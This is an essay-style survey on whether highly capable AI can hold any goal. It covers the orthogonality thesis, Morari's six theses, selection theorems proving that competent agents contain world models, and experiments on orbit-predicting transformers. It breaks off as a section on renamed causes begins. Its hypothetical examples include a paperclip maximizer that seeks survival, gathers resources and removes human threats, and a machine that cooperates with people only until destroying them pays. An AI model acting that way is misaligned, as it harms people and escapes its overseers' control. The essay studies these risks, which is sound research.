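# Does capability require self-knowledge, causal understanding and error correction, and do these limit a system's goals?

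## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a highly capable system could pursue any goal. Some hold that a system's skill at reaching goals is independent of what those goals are, so a machine could outthink every human and still pursue something worthless or destructive. Others hold that a system needs certain traits to become that capable, and that these traits limit which goals it can hold. They usually cite four traits. A causal model is information about what would change if someone altered one thing from outside. A self-model is information a system has about itself, such as its abilities, its place in the world and its goals. Error correction means detecting a departure from some standard and acting to remove it. Models of other agents predict what others believe, want and will do.

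*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Dung (2024), points out that much of the case for regarding advanced AI as a threat to humanity assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might have morally bad goals. Dung defends the assumption but grants that the contrary view has some appeal, since smarter people tend to learn and reason better, presumably about morality too. In a summary of the article, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, draws the opposite lesson from a list that includes Darwin and Einstein but also the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. Neither set of examples settles much, because all these people had a human brain and a human upbringing, and either could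 explain whatever link there is between intelligence and decency in people.

### Capability and goals

Capability is how reliably a system achieves a wide range of goals across varied conditions. Armstrong defines artificial intelligence in nearly the same way and adds that the system's inner workings are irrelevant as long as it gets results. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" slightly differently, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The difference matters here because Bostrom's definition includes prediction, whereas under Armstrong's it would be a discovery that effective systems predict.

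A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with something else. Survival is the standard example of an instrumental goal. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a machine that no longer exists cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips, so almost any final goal gives it a reason to survive.

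It is hard to tell from outside whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Armstrong offers a rough test for whether a system has a goal at all: it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. But a system that accumulates money from every starting position also passes, and it may want the money itself or only something that money buys. An observer could learn which only from a situation where the two goals would lead the system to act differently.

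### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave the independence view its standard form and named it the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that, with minor exceptions, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or maximizing the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can reach.

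The paperclip maximizer is now the standard example. Such a machine need not hate anyone. If it were powerful enough, it would have instrumental reasons to gather resources without limit and remove threats, and Bostrom notes that humans may be threats and are certainly resources. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares the machine to people with an incentive to make paperclips. If rich aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat in the meantime. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem.

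The orthogonality thesis has narrow exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He defends the thesis for the remaining goals.

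One well-known objection appeals to moral truth. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a vastly intelligent mind would discover this and, being rational, pursue them. It puts the odds that the thesis is true near 50%. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, arguing that an agent could be superb at planning, which is all the thesis means by intelligence, yet lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts or act on them.

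### The argument in two steps

The argument from traits does without moral facts. Its first step is that competence requires certain traits. Its second is that those traits narrow the goals a competent system can have. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, gives a recent and unusually complete version, in six theses:

- **Thesis 1.** How much of the world a system can control rises in proportion to how accurate and how complex a picture of it the system carries inside.
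- **Thesis 2.** A sufficiently accurate representation of a complex world includes the system itself, as a part of that world that depends on the rest.
- **Thesis 3.** Such a representation necessarily produces ethical cognition, which Morari defines as "concern for the integrity of the systems one is embedded in".
- **Thesis 3a.** A gap between ethical knowledge and ethical action is a shortage of intelligence, because it shows that the system has not integrated what it knows with what it does.
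- **Thesis 4.** Some physical processes are computationally irreducible: nobody can learn their outcome faster than by letting them run. No intelligence can therefore absorb its whole environment, and its dependence is permanent.
- **Thesis 5.** Managing anything complex means dividing a goal into subgoals, which then conflict, and the machinery for settling the conflicts is functionally equivalent to ethics.

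Theses 1 and 2 belong to the first step of the argument, and Thesis 3 to the second. Thesis 5 covers both steps with a different argument, which starts from the need to break problems down and ends with the impossibility of a single goal. Morari concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false for every physical intelligence and that the paperclip maximizer is a logical contradiction.

Either step can be true without the other. If only the first is true, a paperclip maximizer needs an accurate understanding of physics and of its own abilities, a way to catch its mistakes, and good predictions about the people who might stop it. All of these would make it better at producing paperclips. Bostrom can accept this, and he expects agents with very different final goals to seek knowledge and better reasoning as means to those goals.

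If only the second step is true, and every system that examines itself closely ends up dropping narrow goals, a system that got its results without self-examination would still keep them. Arbital describes agents of roughly this kind, which exist only as mathematical formulas. With unlimited computing power they optimize whatever goal they are given, and the simplest of them cannot reflect on themselves. The article concedes that these simple formulas leave open the possibility that self-reflection would overturn the thesis. Morari considers a real case, biological evolution, which has reshaped a planet without representing anything. Morari replies that evolution is not intelligent, and that an AI without representations would lose the ability to plan and invent that makes the paperclip maximizer frightening. That may well be right, but it restates the first step, which needs its own evidence.

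Both steps could also be true without the conclusion following, if they refer to different kinds of self-model. A warehouse robot needs a self-model good enough to track the position of its arms. A self-model that altered a system's goals would presumably have to be much richer, and cover what the system depends on or where its goals came from. If competence requires only the simpler kind, and that kind doesn't affect goals, a competent system could still have any goal.

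### Senses of "requires" and "constrains"

"Competence requires a self-model" can be true by definition, and Morari comes close to making it so in Thesis 3a. Morari describes intelligence as the integration of knowledge into action, which implies that a system that knows what is ethical and does otherwise is not fully intelligent. Morari denies building the conclusion into the definition, arguing that this only completes a definition the other side already uses. Arbital replies to all definitions of this type that a machine that can enclose a star to harvest its energy has the same power whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

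A more informative claim is that good performance requires the trait, so any system that achieves certain results must have it, however it was built. A proof of such a claim is called a selection theorem. Theses 1 and 2 are claims of this kind. Morari does not claim to have proved them, and lists as unfinished work a rigorous demonstration that optimizing at world scale requires an integrated cognitive architecture.

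Or the trait may merely be the usual route to competence. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, observes that large language models learn from human writing and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. But that is only one way of making a capable system, and another way might leave the values out. Heylighen also makes a stronger claim, that a mind with no values for judging what is relevant would be overwhelmed by possibilities. The example is a game of chess, which allows some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences if there are about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns. This shows that a system needs some guide to what deserves attention, but not that the guide has to be humane. Chess is also an awkward example, since chess programs beat every human player while pursuing nothing except a win. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* quotes an online commentator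 who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

"Constrains" is just as ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means that the traits rule a goal out, which is Morari's position on paperclips. The same draft distinguishes two claims of this strength. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are some goals no human-designed superintelligence could have, and "convergence" is the claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the orthogonality thesis, but it isn't reassuring by itself, because the missing goals might be the good ones. In the comments on Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, and that human values seem more likely to be ruled out than paperclips.

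A weaker constraint makes a goal improbable but not impossible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that one is unlikely to win out among agents that compete and rebuild themselves. The maximizer would have to keep translating "paperclip", a loose human concept, into the terms of each new physics it learned, and rivals that aimed directly at greater intelligence would not have to do this. The argument draws partly on Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, that an agent's beliefs and values do not separate cleanly. The essay concludes that the winners would want more intelligence, and says explicitly that they might not care whether humans survive.

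A trait has a still weaker effect if it changes the means but not the final goal. *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, argues that the case for orthogonality is strong for final goals but weak for the process of pursuing them. Limits on means would be useful if they kept a paperclip maximizer from harming anyone, but they may not last. In Bostrom's example, a machine that wants digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as that yields more digits, but would turn on them as soon as destroying them yielded more. The same worry applies to Morari's Thesis 3, because Morari describes the reasoning behind it as self-interested. Its limits would then hold only as far as the system depends on others.

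### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may still be hard in practice. Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) restates the point for current debates by saying that most definitions of artificial general intelligence describe what a system can do and leave open what it pursues.

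Writers also distinguish weak and strong forms of the possibility claim, but they define them differently. In Arbital, the weak form is that a suitable agent exists among possible designs, and the strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) calls the thesis weak if each pairing of intelligence and goal works in some environment, and strong if it works in every environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the system's environment, so they count only against that strong form.

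Whether a capable system can have a harmful goal and how likely it is to have one are separate questions, and people wrongly draw conclusions about each from the other. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett start from the thesis that greater intelligence does not necessarily make a machine more moral, and infer that greater intelligence alone cannot reduce the danger from AI. This does not follow, because something can reduce a danger without always preventing it, as exercise does with heart disease. Heylighen makes the reverse mistake, arguing that the thesis does not apply to language models because they give ethical answers by default. The thesis covers all possible designs, so one well-behaved family of machines does not refute it. Heylighen's argument about drowning in possibilities, unlike this one, would count against the thesis if it were sound.

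Estimating how likely an AI is to have harmful goals requires an account of where its goals come from. Tarsney asks what an agent would do if its final goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. That is a sensible way to represent complete ignorance about an agent, but it poorly describes how companies train AI. Even if harmful goals vastly outnumber harmless ones, we need a premise about training to conclude that a trained system will probably have a harmful one. Bostrom supplied one in 2012, when he judged that a machine with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models have made that less obvious, since they pick up human ways of evaluating things without anyone writing the values down, though a model can produce humane text without having humane final goals.

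## What has been proved about world models and causal knowledge

Knowledge of the surrounding world has the strongest proofs behind it of all the traits that competence is said to require. A world model is information in a system from which someone could predict the results of the system's actions. A causal model also covers changes made from outside. Since 2024, researchers have proved several selection theorems, which show that sufficiently competent agents must contain such models. These theorems improve on a 1970 result that is known for its slogan but has a much weaker proof.

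### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The slogan spread to control theory, biology and neuroscience, and people often read it as proof that whatever controls a system must in some sense understand it.

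The theorem itself proves much less. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made outcomes as predictable as possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must take one fixed action in each state of the system. Conant and Ashby treated this mapping from states to actions as the regulator's model. But the mapping can assign the same action to every state, so a heater stuck on one setting would count as a model of the room if no other policy kept the temperature steadier. The theorem also covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025).

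The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a more exact relative of the theorem. In its classical form, it holds that a controller that reliably cancels a class of disturbances in a linear system must contain a copy of the process that generates them (Ruffini 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*). To cancel a steady hum, for example, the controller has to oscillate at the frequency of the hum. Outside linear systems the principle needs further assumptions, and Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find one of the usual ones hard to motivate. They also note that their own general definition of a model admits trivial cases where the model and the rest of the system never interact, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

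Virgo and colleagues repaired the slogan by redefining what it means to have a model. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other, and pick out a "good set" of joint conditions, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of conditions that the pair never leaves once it is there. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs. For example, if the room is between 19 and 22 °C whenever a thermostat's switch is on, the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature lies in that range. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently, in that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every condition that a careful reasoner would regard as possible. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a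 model of its environment.

The model may be trivial, however. A doorstop does its job by existing, so an observer can only attribute to it the permanent belief that the door is somewhere acceptable. The theorem applies equally to a doorstop and to a detective, whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. This is why Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent's goal.

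Ruffini offers another repair, which compares the outcome with the regulator on and off. Ruffini measures the complexity of a record of the outcome by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. If the record is many bits simpler with the regulator on, the regulator probably shares a good deal of information with the world. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of this reduction in complexity halves the upper limit on the probability of an explanation with only that much shared information. The result doesn't show which facts about the world the shared information covers.

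All these results concern a regulator with one task in one environment, where a fixed response may succeed by luck. The newer theorems have stronger conclusions because they apply only to agents that meet stricter requirements.

### Good decisions under changed conditions

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the agent's goal fixed and vary its conditions through interventions, which are changes imposed on a variable from outside. They prove that an agent that decides well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Only a causal model represents the fact that a falling barometer predicts a storm but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one.

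In this set-up, an agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. A tester changes one or more variables, tells the agent what has changed, and sees what it decides, without retraining it. Telling the agent makes the task easier, so any knowledge needed here is also needed when the agent must work out the change itself. If the agent has zero regret under all such changes, including random mixtures of them, the tester can work out from its decisions the complete causal structure of everything that influences its utility, with all the probabilities. If its regret is small, the tester can work out an approximation, in which the errors grow in proportion to the regret and weak causal links may be missing.

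The random mixtures let a tester measure a probability from an agent's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an agent can bet that a lawn is wet, winning a dollar if it is and losing a dollar if it isn't, or decline to bet. A tester wants to learn the probability *p* that turning on the sprinkler wets the lawn. The tester announces that the sprinkler will run with probability *q*, and that otherwise someone will dry the lawn completely. The bet is worth taking only if *q* × *p* is above one half. If the agent starts betting once *q* passes 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. The agent's decisions determine this number even if no part of the agent stores it. If *p* were below one half, the tester could learn it by soaking the lawn instead of drying it.

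Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To judge their risks well from the first day, without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did this equally well would need the same knowledge.

Data showing only that two variables occur together usually can't settle which causes the other. So the theorem also implies that an agent trained only on such data cannot perform reliably well under interventions on both variables, whatever the learning method, unless something else about the problem reveals which one is the cause.

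The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only decisions that do not change the part of the environment on which the utility depends. This includes a doctor sorting patients by risk but excludes a machine that builds factories to make paperclips. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such machines, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. The agent must also cope with interventions on every relevant variable. This is a strong requirement, but they expect an agent with narrower abilities to have part of the causal model. The theorem also has finely balanced exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, and so never affects the best decision.

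More important for the argument about goals, the model that the tester recovers contains only the causes of the agent's utility. The betting agent has to know about sprinklers, pumps and rain, but it need not know what the water does to a neighbour's cellar unless a flooded cellar affects the lawn. The goal therefore determines what the agent needs to know. It needs to know what affects the goal, but not what pursuing the goal does to everything else. Even if Morari is right that an accurate picture of the world produces concern for the systems one is embedded in, such an agent could remain ignorant of people who only bear the side effects.

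### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their theorem covers agents that act over many steps. They present it as an answer to an old dispute in robotics. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and either-or goals let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine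 or to find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best plan works 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes this holds for every goal up to some depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

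The proof gives a procedure for extracting the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a tester wants to know the probability *P* that pulling a lever opens a gate.

1. The tester sets an either-or goal. The agent can press a red button, pull the lever ten times, and succeed if the gate opens at most *k* times. Or it can press a blue button, pull the lever ten times, and succeed if the gate opens more than *k* times.
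2. Once it has pressed a button, the agent can only keep returning to the lever and pulling it. Its first action is in effect a bet on how often the gate will open.
3. The tester repeats the question with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When *k* is low, "more than *k*" is the better bet. When *k* is high, "at most *k*" is better.
4. The agent changes its bet near the median number of openings. Dividing that number by the number of attempts gives an estimate of *P*.

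If *P* is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten attempts is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches to the red button at *k* = 3, and the tester's estimate is 3/10. A worse agent can switch at the wrong *k*, but only where the odds are close. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could switch at *k* = 2, giving up a 62% chance for a 38% one, but not at *k* = 1, where it would be giving up an 85% chance for a 15% one.

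By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the tester can reconstruct the whole environment. For an agent that is competent up to depth *n*, each estimated probability has an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with *P* = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the limit on the error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001, so making the goals a hundred times as deep lowers the limit by a factor of ten. The limit is higher for agents that may fail more often, but it still holds. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, and its limit at depth 10,001 is about 0.02. For nearly perfect agents and very deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

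The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the error limit at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. The limit drops below *P* only at a depth of about 2,000. An agent can therefore meet this definition of competence while knowing nothing about rare disasters. The theorem supports the general idea behind Morari's first thesis, that controlling the world requires an accurate internal picture of it, but not the claim that control rises in proportion to accuracy.

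Agents that seek only immediate outcomes are an exception. If an agent wants a lamp to be lit at the next step and has two buttons, it only has to know which button is more likely to light it. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no limit on what the probabilities might be. An agent needs a world model only when it has to achieve several things in sequence, because it then has to weigh up chances that combine across steps.

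They tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length, and then reconstructed the environment from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the reconstructed probabilities.

| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
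|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The errors fell as the agents gained experience and as the goals grew deeper, though they barely changed beyond a depth of 50, presumably because the agents' own knowledge limited the accuracy. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the reconstruction, yet it was fairly accurate as long as the agent did well on average. The method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that a tester can extract a model from behaviour. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

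### Random choices and hidden states

Many AI agents choose partly at random, do badly at some tasks and see only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extend the result to such agents.

Nayebi limits the agent's average regret instead of requiring it to do well on every goal. Regret here is the share of the best achievable success rate that the agent loses. Each test is again a bet between two outcomes. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 0.8, and the agent backs the other a fraction *w* of the time. Its success rate is 0.8 − 0.6*w*, so its regret is 0.75*w*. A regret of 0.03 therefore means that it chooses wrongly 4% of the time. When both outcomes have a probability of one half, either choice is equally good and the agent's choice reveals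 nothing about the odds, so the tests have to include some in which one outcome is clearly more likely.

Using averages weakens the guarantee. The theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model for any failure rate below 1, provided the goals are deep enough. Nayebi's limit on the average error includes a term that is at least as large as the average regret and does not shrink as the goals get deeper. An average can be low even when the agent knows nothing about a few parts of the environment.

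Cifuentes still requires the agent to do well on every goal but lets it choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the tester would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also finds simpler questions that work for agents that do not randomize. The tester asks whether the agent would rather aim for the gate to open *r* times in a row or to stay shut *s* times in a row. If the gate's chance of opening, *P*, is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers one opening to the gate staying shut eight times in a row, but prefers the gate staying shut seven times in a row to one opening. These two answers alone place *P* between about 0.19 and 0.20. The error falls roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, and the agent needs to be good only at goals with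 two alternatives.

The two papers state goals differently, which is why they seem to disagree about agents that cannot see the true state of the world. Cifuentes proves that such an agent's choices still reveal the environment's probabilities. Nayebi argues that in general they cannot, because different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations. Cifuentes defines success by the true states, so an agent can reach its goal without noticing. After its first choice, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, and the agent only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes finds this odd and points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it would need to know nothing about how the states change. Cifuentes adds that the proof might also fail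 if the agent were penalized for taking a long time.

Nayebi therefore looks for what an agent must know about its future observations. Simple bets on whether an event will happen are too imprecise, because a perfect agent backs an event with a probability of 0.6 just as it backs one with a probability of 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments that no set of such bets can distinguish. The solution is to have the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a stated chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery, it treats the event's probability as between 70% and 80%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

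Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it found locked an hour ago, and on another day faces the same door after finding it unlocked. It sees the same thing both times, but the right bet on whether the door will open is different. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way on both days and lose on one of them. Nayebi proves a lower bound on regret for any agent whose memory merges histories that require opposite, confident bets. The bound applies only to distinctions that the tests cover, and no theorem of this type can show that an agent must remember something that never affects its score.

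### How much causal knowledge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. The first is association, such as how likely rain is when the barometer is low. The second is intervention, such as how likely rain would be if someone moved the barometer's needle. The third is counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. Each theorem places its agents at one of these levels.

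An agent that decides well under all the interventions Richens and Everitt consider must have the answers to every second-level question about the causes of its utility. This is surprising because the tester sees only one decision about one score under each intervention, but can still work out from these decisions how hidden variables affect one another.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals in a single environment. Suppose two features of an environment always change within the same step. The probabilities of the next state are usually consistent with either feature causing the other, and an agent that knows only those probabilities can still plan perfectly. It would make mistakes only if someone altered one of the features from outside.

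Nayebi shows that the agent's choices reveal the effects of its own actions, which is second-level knowledge, provided that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. They do not reveal counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect. For example, suppose two buttons each light a lamp half the time. In one world, a single hidden coin toss settles both, so on any occasion either both would work or neither would. In another world, exactly one of them would work on any occasion. An agent could press the buttons forever without finding a difference between these worlds, and it would do equally well in both. But if it pressed the left button and the lamp stayed dark, "the right button would have worked" is false in the first world and true in the second. People rely on such comparisons to decide whether an action harmed someone or who is to blame, but an agent can succeed at the tasks in these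 theorems without being able to make them.

### From a world model to goals

The theorems concern the information in an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorems' conditions. So a system can have a world model in this sense without being able to consult it, let alone reflect on it. Arguments that a system will reflect on its place in the world and change its goals therefore need a different kind of evidence.

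If a system can use its model, the model will help it with almost any goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions for any utility that depends on the model's variables, without gathering new data. Small errors in the model cause proportionately small losses. Richens and colleagues likewise write that an accurate world model can serve "*any* well-defined objective". For example, someone who understands how a disease spreads can use the same facts to plan a vaccination campaign or an epidemic.

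The theorem about many goals, though, is not independent evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Richens and colleagues define a general agent as one that receives a goal as an input and does well at whatever goal it receives, so by definition it pursues good and bad goals on request. The theorem does not establish what the agent would pursue for its own sake, if anything. The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is better evidence here because its agent has one fixed utility. If that agent succeeds under sufficiently varied conditions, it ends up with knowledge that would serve other goals just as well. It needs a broad understanding of whatever affects its goal, but it can gain that understanding without taking on other goals.

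Nayebi also derives that a successful agent must keep track of its circumstances internally when the same bet is right in some circumstances and wrong in others, and the current observation does not show which apply. Nayebi compares these persistent internal variables to emotions, which also affect many kinds of behaviour at once, but intends this only as a claim about how the agent is organized. An agent can use the variables to predict which bet will win whatever it values, so they would be as useful to a paperclip maximizer whose factory sometimes loses power as to a nurse whose patients' needs change overnight.

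Someone who extracted a perfect world model from an AI system would still have to observe the system's behaviour to work out its goal. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers who know any two of a system's environment, goal and behaviour can work out the third. Planning derives behaviour from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a model of the environment. Their theorem derives the model from behaviour and the goal.

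An opponent of the orthogonality thesis can argue that a rich enough model of the world would change a system's goals. The theorems do not rule this out, because they do not cover agents whose goals can change. Richens and Everitt fix the utility in advance, and in the other papers the tester supplies the goal. The opponent could accept all these results but would have to add a premise about how knowledge changes a system's goals.

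## Causal and world models in current AI systems

The theorems apply to agents that do well on demanding sets of tasks. Most trained systems never face such tasks, so researchers have to examine what each system has learned. Their experiments often don't distinguish between information about the present state of the world, the ability to predict the next state, and knowledge of what causes what.

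Planetary orbits show the difference between information about the present state, a predictive model and a causal model. Mars's position tonight is information about the present state. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and anyone who continues the ellipse can predict where Mars will be next month without knowing why it goes there. Isaac Newton's law of gravity gives the force on Mars from its mass, the sun's mass and the distance between them, so it can also be used to predict the effects of changes nobody has observed, such as the sun losing half its mass. Continuing the old ellipse would then give the wrong answer, because Mars would leave it.

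### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted their next positions. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

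The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need only a few examples to do this. Given the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The test was fair, since a simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities passed it in all five samples.

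In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary code, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map blurred a circular orbit into a cloud, and such a poor map of the planets' positions would have made it hard to work out forces from distances.

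Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which trained the network to tolerate small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. The first network had learned the shape of the orbit, as Kepler described it, and the second something closer to Newton's account of the force.

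The Kepler version predicted more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor the Newtonian version, and the researchers had to restrict the network's input to produce it. They expect the Newtonian version to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their simulated sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so even that version could not have learned how a heavier sun would affect the orbits.

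These results are compatible with the theorems, since predicting an undisturbed orbit does not require the force.

Networks can also perform well with only partial information about the present state. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on records of the board game Othello, and all of them predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. When they trained the networks further to output the whole board, some often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced boards with exactly the right set of legal moves. These networks had kept enough information about the board for their original training task.

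### Acting well with a poor model

An agent can perform a task well even when its long-range predictions are poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested agents that have a separate component for predicting the results of their actions. In one task, CartPole, the agent slides a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright and balance it. A version of the agent TD-MPC2 that received the exact positions and speeds scored 878, and a version that received a camera image plus the speeds scored 865. But the second version's predictions 30 steps ahead accounted for only 5% of the variation in what followed, compared with 83% for the first.

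TD-MPC2 also learns which actions tend to work and how promising each situation is. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these learned components and made the agent plan with its predictive model alone, versions with accurate predictions did as well as before. Image-based versions with poor predictions lost much of their score on CartPole and on a similar pendulum task, where the agent has to plan many steps ahead to swing the pole up. The removed components had evidently made up for the poor predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these cases as counterexamples to the assumption that success implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all such agents succeed without one.

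These cases are also consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because most of the agents had trained on one task rather than many multi-step goals. An agent's choices may also contain better information than the component engineers call its world model.

### Renamed causes

Language models can answer many causal questions from memory because their training data contains many causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. Researchers try to rule this out by changing the names or facts in the questions.

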